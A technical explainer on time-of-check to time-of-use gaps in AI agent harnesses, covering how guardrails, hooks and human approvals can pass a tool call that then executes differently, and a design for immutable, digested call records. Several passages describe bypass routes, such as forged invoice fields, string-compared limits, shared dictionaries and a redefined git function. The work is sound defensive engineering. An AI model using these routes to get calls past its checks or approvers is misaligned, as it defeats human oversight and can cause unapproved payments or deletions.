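# Time-of-check to time-of-use gaps in AI agents' tool calls

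## How a tool call is checked and executed, and what can go wrong in between

A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault occurs when a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as though it still held. Operating-system researchers described this class of software fault in the 1970s. It now also occurs in AI agents, which are programs where a language model works through a task by proposing actions that other software carries out. In many agents, a rule, a second model or a person checks a proposed action and allows or refuses it before the software carries it out. This check is useful only if the permission still applies to what the software then does.

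### From model output to effect

An agent acts by emitting tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from a model to run a named tool with given arguments. Suppose an agent handles a company's invoices, has just read one from a supplier, and proposes this:

`pay(payee: "Norvik AS", amount: 450)`

Company policy limits a single payment to 500 euros. The call names no currency, and the tool accepts it without one.

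The model only produces text, so it cannot move money itself. The text goes to the harness, the software that receives, checks and runs tool calls. The harness first turns the text into a data object. In the harness that *Agentao* (2026) describes, this object contains an identifier, the tool's name, the decoded arguments, the capability that the name resolves to, and metadata for permission checks. The design also separates selecting a tool from executing it, so a check can run in between.

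A guardrail is a rule, classifier or program that allows, denies or rewrites a tool call before it runs. A harness can let users attach one through a hook, a point where the harness runs user-supplied code, in this case just before a tool executes. Guardrails differ in what they check. The rule-based ones in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) receive the agent's current plan, the proposed call and its arguments, and return a pass, a block or corrective feedback. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) instead uses a language model as the judge, which receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments and the tool's declared schema (the formal list of fields the tool accepts), then answers allow or block. An error, a timeout or a garbled answer counts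 as a block, which engineers call failing closed.

Other guardrails use information from outside the call. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) read the live database before letting a call through, for example to check that an airline reservation is eligible for cancellation. Guardrails that rewrite calls can replace the arguments the model proposed, such as by filling in the currency.

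*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail that rejects any call missing a required field. A schema that required the currency would therefore have stopped the payment early. Here the currency is optional, so the guardrail compares 450 with 500 and allows the call.

Many harnesses require a person to approve consequential actions. The harness pauses the call, shows someone a dialog or a card on their phone, and resumes when they approve. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time. They add that the approver is increasingly another program. A program answers in seconds, but a person may take hours, and the call stays in storage until they respond.

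The last step is dispatch, when the harness hands the call to the tool for execution. The payment tool builds a request to the bank, and software on the other side looks up the payee, fills in whatever the request left out and moves the money. Shell commands go through more steps. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, count five: the harness writes the arguments out, a wrapper passes them to a command interpreter, the interpreter parses them, the operating system forwards them to a program, and the program parses them again. A guardrail attached to a hook has already allowed or blocked the call before most of this processing begins.

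### The same fault in Unix

The standard example comes from *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996). A Unix program runs with full administrator privileges on behalf of an ordinary user and has to save data to a file. It should write only if that user could have written to the file without the program's help. So the program makes two requests to the operating system. The first, `access`, checks whether the user may write to the file with a given name, say `/tmp/X`. The second, `open`, opens the file with that name for writing.

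Between the two requests, an attacker can delete `/tmp/X` and create a link with the same name that points to `/etc/passwd`, the system's password file. The `open` succeeds because the program has administrator privileges, and the user can now write to the password file. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw in the code that logged a session to a file.

The check was correct for the file that `/tmp/X` named at the time. Bishop and Dilger trace the problem to the two ways Unix programs refer to files. A path name is an indirect pointer that the system resolves again on every use. A file descriptor is a handle to one particular file, and no other process can make it point elsewhere. If a program makes two requests using the same path name, another process may therefore change which file the name refers to between them. Using the same descriptor for both requests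 avoids this. An attack requires an interval in which the binding between name and file could change and an attacker with the access rights to change it.

"Norvik AS" is also an indirect name. The guardrail approves a payment to that name, and the payment software later looks up the account number in the company's supplier records. If somebody changes the account number between the approval and the lookup, the payment goes to an account that nobody approved.

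The gap between check and execution is easy to miss in a system diagram. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2013) describe the usual diagram, in which a security checker sits in the path of every system call (a program's request to the operating system) and cannot be bypassed. According to the slides, this looks sound except that it has "no time axis". Diagrams of agents, with a "guardrail" box between the model and its tools, usually lack one too.

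### What has to hold

Call the tool name and arguments that the guardrail or person evaluated the checked call, and the tool name and arguments that the tool received the executed call. A sound path from check to execution then has to meet a requirement in two parts:

1. The executed call equals the checked call.
2. The facts behind the verdict still hold at dispatch.

Neither part substitutes for the other. A harness can preserve the payment call exactly as it was checked, but someone can still edit the supplier record before the call runs. Monitoring the supplier record doesn't prevent a second hook, running after the guardrail, from changing the amount from 450 to 4,500.

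In a recent paper, Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval "commits to exactly the action that executes". They take the second condition from European payment rules, which require the code a payer enters to be tied to the amount and payee the payer sees, so that changing either invalidates the code. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) adds the stricter requirement that the invocation, its protected fields and its effects, as the receiving system interprets them, must all carry authority for the same action.

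The requirement needs its clause about interpretation because "equals" in the first part can mean either identical text or identical meaning. Two programs can interpret the same bytes as different actions, so the checked call and the executed call must have the same meaning, as the tool interprets it, for the requirement to protect anything. Comparing text can also produce false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that a plain string comparison flagged 15 of 35 pairs of commands as changed although both versions denoted the same action.

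### Three kinds of gap

In a **changed call**, the executed call differs from the checked call. The hook that turns 450 into 4,500 is one cause. Another is a harness that passes the same editable object to the guardrail and the tool, so that any code that runs between the check and the execution can alter it. This is an old problem in operating systems. According to course notes from the University of Washington, the system copies a request's parameters before checking them, because the requesting program could otherwise change them after the check.

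A tool call can change before it runs even without an attacker. Yang and colleagues replayed 47,828 shell calls that six developers' coding agents had made on Windows, using probes that recorded what each hop received without executing anything. The Bash tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text on their way to the shell. The share of all calls is lower, and the figure does not transfer directly to other operating systems, which handle command lines differently. One component cut off long quoted arguments at 8,186 units of text, so a guardrail that had read the whole command would have approved a longer command than the one that ran. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases.

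In a **changed state**, the call stays the same, but a file, record or page that the check relied on has changed. The Unix attack and the edited supplier record are both examples. *LEANGUARD* describes a well-formed request to cancel a flight that has already departed. If the guardrail approved the request before departure and the harness dispatched it afterwards, the cancellation is wrong even though the approval was correct when it was made.

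Not every change to the record matters, though. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a data snapshot that an agent has read as validated and ready for promotion. A failed validation and an audit update both raise the snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes promotion unsafe. The second part of the requirement concerns only the facts that the verdict rested on.

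A **different reading** is a gap in which the checker and the tool receive the same data but interpret it differently. The missing currency creates such a gap. The guardrail reads 450 as euros because the policy is in euros. Suppose the payment tool defaults to the currency of the paying account, which is in pounds. At 1.15 euros to the pound, the company pays 517.50 euros, which exceeds the limit of 500, even though the data arrived intact and no record changed. The same kind of gap occurs when a checker reads `%PATH%` as six literal characters and a Windows batch file replaces them with a list of directories.

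The guardrail and the tool can read a call differently without any time passing, so the company would still have overpaid if the check and the payment had happened in the same instant. Bishop and Dilger define a time-of-check to time-of-use fault by an interval between check and use during which something invalidates an assumption, so a pure difference in reading does not meet their definition. Some reports use the name for it anyway, which is understandable because the outcome is the same (the tool does something that nobody approved). But the looser usage can lead an engineer to shorten the interval or lock the record, and neither repair gives the guardrail the currency that the tool assumes.

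Real cases can be hard to classify from a short description. Kodathala and colleagues mention a report of approvals in which a symbolic link, a file name that points to another file, resolved differently from what the dialog had shown. This is a changed state if someone repointed the link after the dialog appeared. It is a different reading if the dialog showed the link's own name while the write followed the link to its target, which would have happened however quickly the person clicked. The University of Cambridge slides divide system call races more coarsely, into those where the checker and the system get different argument values and those where the values match but their interpretation changes. The second group covers the repointed link, but because it is a kind of race, it still assumes that time passes between the check and the use.

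### A young literature

In *Mind the Gap* (August 2025), Lilienthal and Hong present their study as the first of this fault in agents built on language models. They locate the gap between successive tool calls, where an agent reads something with one call and acts on it with the next. In the terms used here, this is a changed state, and the agent's earlier reading is the check.

Eleven months later, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 and sorted them into 17 categories. The time-of-check to time-of-use category contained two papers, the one by Lilienthal and Hong and a follow-up on agents that operate web browsers.

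The figure of two is probably low, because Rashidi states that the search was not exhaustive and each paper could go into only one category. For instance, a paper on permissions that outlive the subtask they were granted for is filed under access control, although the survey traces the problem to the same root cause, authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever". The survey also links the fault to attacks in which a harness vets a tool's description when it first discovers the tool and relies on that description for every later call. None of the papers on either subject cited papers on the other.

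Rashidi also takes a broad view of time-of-check to time-of-use flaws elsewhere. The survey likens them to a flaw in Claude Code that put the use before the check, because a project's code could run before the user had accepted the dialog about trusting the project.

More papers followed in September 2026, including *Approval Laundering* (2026), on approvals in coding agents, and Zheng and colleagues' paper on outside state. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), from November, already cites four papers from that year on human approval and what executes after it.

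## Finding every point where the arguments can change

To find out whether a harness dispatches the call it checked, an auditor has to examine every piece of software that handles the call. The research literature helps little, since neither of the two papers in Rashidi's category for this fault is about harness code that edits the arguments. Developers' documentation is more useful because it often gives the order in which a harness validates, rewrites and runs a call. But documentation describes how a program should behave, and the order can change between releases, so the auditor also has to read the code of the installed version.

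### The procedure

An audit traces one call from the model's raw text to the tool:

1. List every stage that handles the call, ending where the tool acts.
2. For each stage, note what it reads besides the call (settings, environment variables, a database) and which parts of the call it writes.
3. Mark whether the check comes before or after the stage. If there are several checks, such as a guardrail followed by a person, do this for each.

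A stage that writes to the call after the check can change the call. If a stage looks up outside data after the check, the state may have changed since then. Where the checker and the tool each interpret the data, they may read it differently. For the invoice agent, one line of the list might record that the schema validator reads the account's currency, writes the `currency` field and runs after the guardrail. That line is enough to reveal a fault, because the validator can change the call after the guardrail has checked it.

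The list should include routes that avoid the check. Anthropic's reference for hooks in Claude Code documents some. When a user mentions a file in a prompt with `@`, Claude Code inserts the file's contents without a tool call, so a hook that guards file reads doesn't run. On Windows machines without Git Bash, Claude Code offers the model a PowerShell tool instead of a Bash tool, so a hook that matches only Bash never runs.

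### From text to arguments

Models usually write arguments as JSON, a text format for structured data, and parsing alone can alter a call. JavaScript's standard parser stores numbers as floating-point values, so it turns the record number 9007199254740993 into 9007199254740992, while Python's keeps every digit. JSON syntax also lets an object repeat a field, in which case Python's parser keeps the last value and some others keep the first.

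These differences matter when the checker and the tool parse the text separately. The problem is more serious when the checker's parser ignores a field that the tool uses. Suppose the payment tool gains an optional `account` field, which overrides the account number in the supplier records. The guardrail's parser predates this change and discards fields it doesn't recognise. A forged invoice then leads the model to propose a payment of 450 to Norvik AS with the forger's account number in the new field. The supplier is approved and the amount is permitted, so the guardrail allows the call and the tool pays the forger.

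As with the missing currency, locking the arguments wouldn't have helped. The guardrail should have rejected any call containing a field it had no rule for. For duplicate fields and long numbers, parsing the text once and giving the checker and the tool the same result is enough.

In a sample from OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a documentation page for the TypeScript version of its Agents SDK (a library for building agents), the guardrail and the SDK parse a tool call's arguments separately. The guardrail parses the raw argument string and searches the `text` field for secrets, while the SDK parses the arguments according to a schema and passes the resulting object to the tool. Both get the same value here because the schema contains a single plain text field. If a developer later added a default or a conversion to the schema, the tool would receive a value that the guardrail had never examined.

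Type coercion converts a value to the type specified in the schema. Models sometimes put numbers in quotation marks, and a lenient harness converts `"4500"` to 4500 instead of rejecting the call. If this happens after the check, the guardrail checks the value as text. If its limit of 500 was also loaded from a settings file as text, the guardrail compares the two strings character by character. Because `"4500"` sorts before `"500"`, it allows the payment, and the tool receives the number 4500.

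Default values are a common cause of changed calls. In the earlier payment example, the tool supplied the default currency, but often the harness does this. Suppose a schema validator runs after the guardrail and fills in optional fields that the model left out. The guardrail again allows the 450, and the validator then adds `currency: "GBP"`. At the same assumed rate, the payment is 450 × 1.15 = 517.50 euros, over the limit as before. If the validator ran first, the guardrail would receive 450 pounds and could convert the amount and block the payment.

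Where the default is added also affects detection. If the harness adds the currency, the executed call differs from the checked call, and a log of both will show the extra field. If the tool fills it in internally, the two logged calls are identical, and the auditor has to know the tool's defaults to notice the change. Claude Code rejects input that fails its schema before it runs any hook, which is the safer order. An auditor of another harness should confirm that it also inserts defaults before hooks run, since validating input and filling in defaults can be separate steps.

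Template and variable expansion replaces a placeholder with a value. If the payee is still `{{current_supplier}}` during the check, the guardrail can approve only the placeholder. Claude Code makes at least two such replacements before its hooks run. It turns file paths into absolute ones, and it fills in the call that requests the user's approval for a plan. That call typically arrives empty because the model has written the plan to a file, so Claude Code adds the plan's text and the file's path.

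Credentials are a reasonable exception. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, lists credential injection among the uses of hooks. If the harness inserts a password before a guardrail sends the arguments to an outside model for judgement, that model receives the password too. It therefore makes sense to insert the password after the check, provided the code that inserts it can write only to the credential field.

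### Hooks that rewrite the call

Hooks need particular attention because users write them and they can replace any argument. Claude Code accepts replacements at two points. `PreToolUse` hooks run before every tool call. `PermissionRequest` hooks run when Claude Code is about to ask the user for permission, and they can allow the call with different arguments. By then, a guardrail attached to `PreToolUse` has already checked the call. In Anthropic's example, the `PermissionRequest` hook changes the command to `npm run lint`.

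The order of hooks within a single hook point also matters. Claude Code runs all matching hooks in parallel, and they finish in no fixed order, so Anthropic advises developers not to write hooks that depend on another hook having run first. A validator registered next to a rewriting hook can therefore approve the model's original arguments while the tool receives the rewritten ones. Crush, another coding agent, also runs hooks in parallel but applies their results in the order of its configuration file. The last rewrite takes effect, and the first denial stands regardless of what other hooks return. However, a hook's approval still covers only the arguments that the hook received.

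In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), hooks are called callbacks. According to Google's *Types of Callbacks*, a Python agent with a list of callbacks runs them in order and stops at the first one that returns a result. If a callback approves a tool call by returning nothing, the next one runs and may edit the arguments. An empty dictionary doesn't count as a result before a tool call either, so returning one doesn't block the tool.

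ADK also has plugins, which apply to a whole application. codehalwell's *Callbacks and Plugins*, a third-party guide that cites the source code, reports that plugins run before the callbacks of individual agents. If a company writes its payment limit as a plugin so that it covers every agent, any edits made by an agent's own callbacks happen after the check.

Claude Code has a partial safeguard against the same problem in auto mode, where a classifier on a server, instead of a person, reviews the input that the model wrote. If a hook then changes that input without returning its own decision, Claude Code can deny the changed call. In some sessions, Claude Code also invites the model to propose the changed version itself so that the server can review it. If the model repeats that version exactly, the hooks run again and can still deny the call, but Claude Code ignores any further changes they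 make, so if the call runs, it runs as reviewed. One exception is that, in those same sessions, a command hook from a settings file can change Bash commands and file edits without causing this denial.

### Shared objects

Code can also change a call's arguments without returning anything. Python and JavaScript pass dictionaries and objects by reference, so the receiving function gets the original rather than a copy. If the guardrail, the tool and another function all hold a reference to the same dictionary, an edit by any of them changes it for all three.

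In this example, the guardrail checks the amount and then waits for a moment, as it might while writing to a remote log. Another hook edits the dictionary during the wait:

```python
import asyncio

async def guardrail(args):
    allowed = args["amount"] <= 500
    await asyncio.sleep(0.1)       # e.g. writing to a remote log
    return allowed

async def other_hook(args):
    args["amount"] = 4500          # edits the shared dictionary

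async def run(args):
    allowed, _ = await asyncio.gather(guardrail(args), other_hook(args))
    if allowed:
        print("pay", args)         # stands in for the payment tool

asyncio.run(run({"payee": "Norvik AS", "amount": 450}))
```

The program prints a payment of 4,500. `gather` starts the guardrail first, and the guardrail compares 450 with 500 and stores `True`. At `await`, the guardrail yields control, and the other hook runs and changes the amount to 4,500. When the guardrail resumes, it returns the stored `True`, and the program passes the edited dictionary to the tool. The guardrail contains no mistake, and the other hook might have a legitimate purpose, such as correcting an amount from an invoice.

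In a single-threaded program, other code can interfere only where a function waits, so an auditor can search for `await` between the check and dispatch. With multiple threads, that search isn't enough, because the operating system can switch to other code at almost any moment. According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* for the Python Agents SDK, ordinary synchronous tools have run on worker threads since version 0.8.0. Any other code that still holds a reference to the arguments could edit them while such a tool is running. The changelog also lists a fix in version 0.13.0 for a race in the code that runs batches of tools, but doesn't describe what the race affected.

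Whether a hook shares the harness's dictionary depends on how the harness calls it. Claude Code passes the tool call to shell-command hooks as JSON text, so each script works on a separate copy. A hook that runs inside the harness's process may get the dictionary itself, and some documentation encourages developers to edit it. Sample code from Google Cloud assigns new values to the tool's arguments under a comment about modifying them "in-place". The sample callback returns a dictionary, which skips the tool. If it made the same edits and returned nothing, the tool would run with the edited arguments.

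Copying the dictionary before the check is the obvious repair, and the usual way of doing it is incomplete. A shallow copy duplicates the top level and keeps references to whatever is nested inside:

```python
call = {"payee": {"name": "Norvik AS", "account": "1111"}, "amount": 450}
checked = dict(call)                 # shallow copy

call["amount"] = 4500                # checked["amount"] is still 450
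call["payee"]["account"] = "9999"    # checked["payee"]["account"] is now "9999"
```

The copy protects the amount because it is a top-level value. The payee is a nested dictionary that `call` and `checked` share, so the new account number appears in both. An approved amount can then go to an unapproved account. Python's `copy.deepcopy` duplicates the nested values too, but the harness can still edit the result unless it makes the copy immutable.

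Anthropic's guide tells developers to return a new object and never edit the original arguments. Its sample hook, which redirects file writes to a safe directory, builds the new object with a shallow copy. That is enough for a file write because the path and contents are plain strings. If a developer reused the pattern for a tool with nested arguments, the new object would still share the inner values with the original.

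### Guardrails that run alongside the agent

Everything so far assumes that the harness waits for a verdict before dispatching the call, but some guardrails run in parallel with the agent to save time. OpenAI's TypeScript SDK does this by default for input guardrails, which examine the user's initial request. Its documentation warns that the model may already have run tools by the time a guardrail triggers.

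Suppose the invoice agent's guardrail takes two seconds to check a request, while the model takes one second to propose a payment. By default, the two run in parallel, so the tool can send the money before the guardrail raises its error. The error ends the run but doesn't reverse the payment. Setting `runInParallel` to `false` makes the SDK finish the check before it calls the model.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking guardrails when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel ones when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work. Starting the agent before the check finishes is usually harmless if the agent only reads or drafts, and the harness can discard the result. The harness can't simply discard a payment or a file deletion. Even a blocking input guardrail doesn't examine the arguments of later tool calls, because the model hasn't written them when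 the guardrail runs. It also runs only for the first agent in a chain.

The SDK provides tool guardrails, which can check a call's arguments before the tool runs and reject the call. Developers attach them to individual function tools. OpenAI's hosted tools and its built-in tools for controlling a computer, running shell commands and applying patches don't use these guardrails, so an auditor can't assume every tool in an agent has one.

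A late verdict is also hard to enforce once tools have started. When Strands Agents, another framework, runs several tools concurrently, all of them have launched by the time a cancellation arrives during the batch, and each tool has to check for the cancellation itself to stop early. Harness code can also fail to stop tools. Version 0.14.1 of OpenAI's Python SDK included a fix to stop tools in streamed runs after an input guardrail was known to have triggered, according to NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1*. The wording implies that tools could keep running in earlier versions.

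Hooks can have similar gaps. In Claude Code, a hook that returns an asynchronous response lets the agent continue without waiting and can't block or modify anything, so it is suitable only for logging. Before version 2.1.208, a tool call could proceed if someone interrupted the agent while a `PreToolUse` callback was still pending, but Claude Code now cancels the call. Where an application supplies its own permission prompt, `PermissionRequest` hooks run at the same time and the first decision applies, so a tool call can be approved before a slower check refuses it.

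An auditor should also note what the harness does when a check returns no result. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the tool doesn't run if an in-process `PreToolUse` callback times out. But if a hook relies on a tool from an external server that isn't connected, Claude Code records an error and continues execution. The same guardrail logic would therefore fail closed as an in-process callback but fail open as a hook that relies on a disconnected server.

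### Storage, resumption and retries

Many harnesses serialise a call (turn it into text or bytes) to store it in a queue or database, then rebuild it before running it. The rebuilt call can differ from the original. When writing JSON, JavaScript leaves out fields whose value is `undefined`, and the receiving program may then fill them with its own defaults. Python turns numeric dictionary keys into text. Some queues store only a reference to the call, such as the ID of a draft payment, so an edit to the draft changes what the tool receives. The reliable place for a check is in the receiving program, after it has rebuilt the call.

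When a tool in OpenAI's SDK needs approval, the run stops and returns a state object, which the application can save and use to resume the run after a decision. Before then, a developer may install a new version of the software with different defaults or a different format for saved runs. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.9.1* lists three relevant fixes in the Python SDK. The first preserves nested agents' approval state when the SDK writes a run to JSON and reads it back. The second keeps the cached data for resuming nested agents separate for each run, and the third sets an explicit policy for reading older formats. The notes contain no report of an altered call running, but the fixes show how much a harness has to reconstruct before it can resume a run correctly.

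In non-interactive use, a Claude Code hook can defer a tool call, and Claude Code runs the `PreToolUse` hooks on the same call again when an application resumes the session. Until then, the call stays in the session's transcript on disk, which is kept for 30 days by default. Claude Code ignores any arguments a hook rewrites while deferring a call, so the hook has to rewrite them again when the session resumes. The permission mode may also differ, because the resumed run keeps only plan mode and otherwise starts in the mode a new run would use.

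Sometimes the model retries by proposing the action again. For example, after a denial in Claude Code's auto mode, a hook can have Claude Code tell the model that it may retry. The original denial stands, and the new proposal is a new tool call with its own check. Code close to the tool can also retry by resending a request after a network error. If this code kept the model's original arguments and the guardrail had replaced them, the retry sends the original arguments instead of the replacement. Retry code should resend the call that passed the check. If it has to rebuild the arguments, for example to refresh an expired date, the new version needs another check.

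### Shells and file paths

Shell commands can change late, in ways that a hook can't fully observe. Yang and colleagues recorded altered Bash calls on Windows, and a documented Claude Code feature provides another example. Hooks that run at the start of a session can write to an environment file, and Claude Code runs that file's contents as shell code before each later Bash command. Anthropic's example adds a project directory to `PATH`, the list of places where the shell looks for programs, but the file could also define a function called `git`. A guardrail could then approve `git status` exactly as the model proposed it, and the shell would run the function instead of the Git program. An auditor therefore has to treat the environment file as part of every Bash call and find out which programs can write to it.

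Claude Code also lets users restrict a hook to certain shell commands with a pattern such as `rm *`. If Claude Code can't work out which commands a line would run, it runs the hook anyway. Even so, Anthropic describes the filter as best-effort and recommends the permission system for rules that must always hold.

File paths cause the opposite problem when a harness converts them correctly but the check expects another form. For its file tools, Claude Code expands the home-directory sign `~` and relative paths before the hooks run, so the model can't avoid a path rule by spelling the same location differently. On Windows, however, the hook receives a path with backslashes, so a rule that searches for `/src/` never matches and the call proceeds. Converting the separators before comparing fixes this. Even an absolute path can lead to a different file if someone repoints a link.

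### Where the check should stand

Two research designs fix the order of steps so that most of these transformations happen before the check. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed control layer for agents, converts every action to a canonical form (a single agreed way to write the same data) before it applies any policy. According to the paper, calls to different tools can request the same operation but differ in parameter names, field order, defaults and the format of the surrounding message. A rule written for one tool's syntax would miss the same operation requested through another tool. Because the canonical form is stable, an auditor can also re-evaluate an action later under the same policy.

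*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* also starts by putting the action in canonical form, then checks its individual fields and effects. It then issues a single-use permission for that exact action, which the harness spends to obtain the right to execute. The action can run only through a controlled interface. This order protects the call only if the tool receives the version that passed the check. If the harness checks the canonical form but sends the model's original text to the tool, that text is interpreted a second time, and the result may differ from what was checked.

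A late check, run by code next to the tool, may have the final arguments but little information about what the user asked for. OpenAI recommends placing validation next to the tool that causes the side effect and warns against relying only on checks of the agent's input and output. For consequential actions, it is reasonable to use both an early guardrail that compares the proposal with the request and a late one that enforces fixed limits on the final arguments. The table describes where the late check goes.

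| Stage | Possible change | Where the check should stand |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Checker and tool get different values from the same text, or the checker ignores a field | After parsing, on the object the tool will receive; reject fields without a rule |
| Type coercion | Text becomes a number, or a number loses digits | After conversion |
| Default values | The harness or the tool adds a currency | After the harness adds defaults; require any field the tool would otherwise fill in |
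| Template and variable expansion | A placeholder becomes a real payee or path | After expansion, except for credentials |
| Hooks | Another hook replaces the arguments or edits a shared dictionary | After the last hook that can write to the call |
| Parallel guardrails | The tool starts before the verdict | Before dispatch, with the harness waiting |
| Queues and serialisation | Fields disappear, types change or a stored reference leads to new data | On the receiving side, after the program rebuilds the call |
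| Pause and resume | Stored data, software or settings change during the wait | Again on resumption |
| Retries | Retry code uses the original arguments or rebuilds them | Before each attempt, unless the retry resends the checked call unchanged |
| Shell and path resolution | The shell expands text or runs other code first; a path has another form | On the final program, arguments and full path; avoid the shell where possible |

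## Making one immutable record of the call

A harness can prevent a call from changing between the check and dispatch by completing every transformation first, copying the result into a call record that no code can edit, and using that record for both steps. Operating systems protect the parameters of system calls in the same way.

Kodathala and colleagues built an approval gateway that stores a description of each tool call, requests approval for that description and executes only what it stored. In scripted trials, the gateway stopped attempts to substitute a different call after approval. The same attempts succeeded every time when an approval covered a whole run or session instead of one call.

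### The algorithm

For the invoice agent's payment, the harness would go through these steps:

1. **Parse** the model's text once. Reject duplicate fields and any field that the guardrail has no rule for.
2. **Fill in defaults**, including those the tool would otherwise supply. The currency becomes `GBP` here.
3. **Resolve names.** "Norvik AS" becomes an account number, and a relative path becomes a full one.
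4. **Deep-copy and freeze** the result, together with the tool's identity and the context of the request.
5. **Write the copy in canonical form**, so that equal calls give equal bytes.
6. **Compute a digest** of those bytes. A digest is a short cryptographic fingerprint, such as a SHA-256 hash.
7. **Evaluate** the record. The guardrail or person judges the record and no other version of the call.
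8. **Compare at dispatch.** Build the tool's request from the record, compute the request's digest and stop if the two digests differ.
9. **Execute** the request.
10. **Store the tool's receipt**, which lists what the tool received and did, next to the record.

In outline, the code looks like this:

```python
def run_call(text, context):
    args = parse_strict(text)                              # 1
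    args = fill_defaults(args)                             # 2
    args = resolve_names(args)                             # 3
    record = freeze(deepcopy({"args": args, **context}))   # 4
    data = canonical(record)                               # 5
    digest = sha256(data)                                  # 6

    if guardrail(record) != "allow":                       # 7
        return "blocked"

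    request = build_request(record)                        # 8
    if sha256(canonical(request)) != digest:
        return "stopped: the call changed"

    save(data, digest)               # before execution, in case of a crash
    receipt = execute(request)                             # 9
    save_receipt(digest, receipt)                          # 10
    return receipt
```

An auditor can confirm with a text search that no line after step 4 uses `args`. Any hook that rewrites arguments has to run before step 4, because a later change would require a new record and a new check.

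The comparison in step 8 catches mistakes that `build_request` makes when it builds the request from the record, such as dropping or converting a field. The check is more useful when the tool runs in another process and the code next to the tool does the comparison.

Passwords are the exception. The record can contain a credential's name, such as `bank-main`, and the harness inserts the actual password after step 8.

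### What the record has to contain

What a call does depends on more than its arguments. Yang and colleagues define the action of a shell command as the program, its ordered arguments, any control operators, the working directory, the environment variables relevant to the task, and the standard input. For a structured tool such as `pay`, they count only the argument values that the tool function receives, so the payment's record needs no working directory. Limiting a command's record to relevant environment variables is sensible because a record of the whole environment would contain secrets and would differ between two identical calls whenever an unrelated variable changed.

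The tool itself can also change. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, notes that software may discover, update or revoke tools while an agent is working. It recommends that every tool definition include a name, a version and an input schema. To detect changes, *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, stores a SHA-256 checksum over the names and input schemas of each set of tools. The server and the program that runs the agent both verify the checksum before any query, and a mismatch stops the run. A harness could put the same checksum in each call record. The checksum wouldn't reveal new code behind an unchanged schema, so the record should also include the version of the tool's software.

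The record should also identify who is asking. Kodathala and colleagues include the user, the session, the agent's identifier, the claimed origin of the request and the time. They leave out the agent's explanation of the call because it doesn't affect what the tool does and a compromised agent could use it to mislead an approver.

*AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), which proposes rules for governing deployed agents, adds the workspace, task, policy revision and an operation identifier to the record. The harness keeps the same identifier when it dispatches the same intended effect again and uses a new one for a new effect. Suppose Norvik AS sends two invoices for 450 on the same day. If their payments have different identifiers, the bank can pay both and still ignore a repeated request for either.

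| Field | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Tool identity and version | An update changes what `amount` means, and the new version runs a call that the guardrail checked against the old one |
| All arguments, with defaults | A field outside the record, such as `account`, redirects an approved payment |
| Target | The supplier's name leads to a different account at execution |
| Working directory, environment and standard input, for commands | `rm -r build` runs in a different project from the one the guardrail considered |
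| User, agent and session | A second agent, or a live session, uses a permission that a test session obtained |
| Operation identifier | A retry pays twice, or the bank mistakes a second invoice for a retry |
| Policy revision | The company lowers its limit to 400, and a stored verdict for 450 still counts |

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* describes an action manifest that covers most of these fields. It includes a digest of the action, a single-use number, the user or service with authority for the action, the policy version and the revision of the adapter (the code that translates the call for the tool). If someone presents the same data for another workspace or under another user, the manifest's digest changes and the system rejects the action.

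Adding fields to the record also causes more rejections. A payment that waits overnight for approval would fail the comparison if the harness installed a harmless tool update in the meantime. Repeating the check is acceptable for a payment, but a harness could reasonably leave the policy revision out of the record for a tool that only reads public web pages.

### One spelling for equal calls

The same data can be written in JSON in many ways. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020), also known as RFC 8785, defines a single canonical form. It is an informational document, not an internet standard, but several open-source programs implement it.

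JCS removes whitespace between JSON elements and sorts the fields of every object by name, including nested objects. It writes numbers and strings as JavaScript does, then encodes the text as UTF-8. It doesn't allow duplicate field names, and a program that follows the scheme must stop with an error if it encounters an infinite number or invalid Unicode.

Suppose the model names the currency this time. These two texts describe the same payment:

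```json
{"tool": "pay", "args": {"payee": "Norvik AS", "amount": 450, "currency": "EUR"}}

{"args": {"currency": "\u0045UR", "amount": 4.5e2, "payee": "Norvik AS"}, "tool": "pay"}
```

The second text has a different field order, writes the amount in scientific notation and uses an escape sequence for the letter E. JCS turns both into the same bytes, so both have the same digest:

```json
{"args":{"amount":450,"currency":"EUR","payee":"Norvik AS"},"tool":"pay"}
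```

Engineers sometimes approximate this by sorting the fields and removing the spaces with their language's standard JSON library. This can cause false mismatches between languages. Python reads `4.5e2` as a floating-point number and writes it back as `450.0`, while JavaScript writes `450`. By default, Python also writes "å" as an escape sequence, while JavaScript writes the letter itself. If a Python guardrail and a JavaScript payment service each computed a digest, either difference would make the service reject an unchanged payment. Using a tested JCS library on both sides prevents both problems.

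JCS deliberately leaves Unicode strings as they are, so two names that look identical on screen can have different digests. For example, the "å" in "Blåfjell AS" can be one character or an "a" followed by a combining ring. The harness can convert supplier names to a single form in step 3, but it shouldn't convert file names, because some file systems treat the two spellings as different files.

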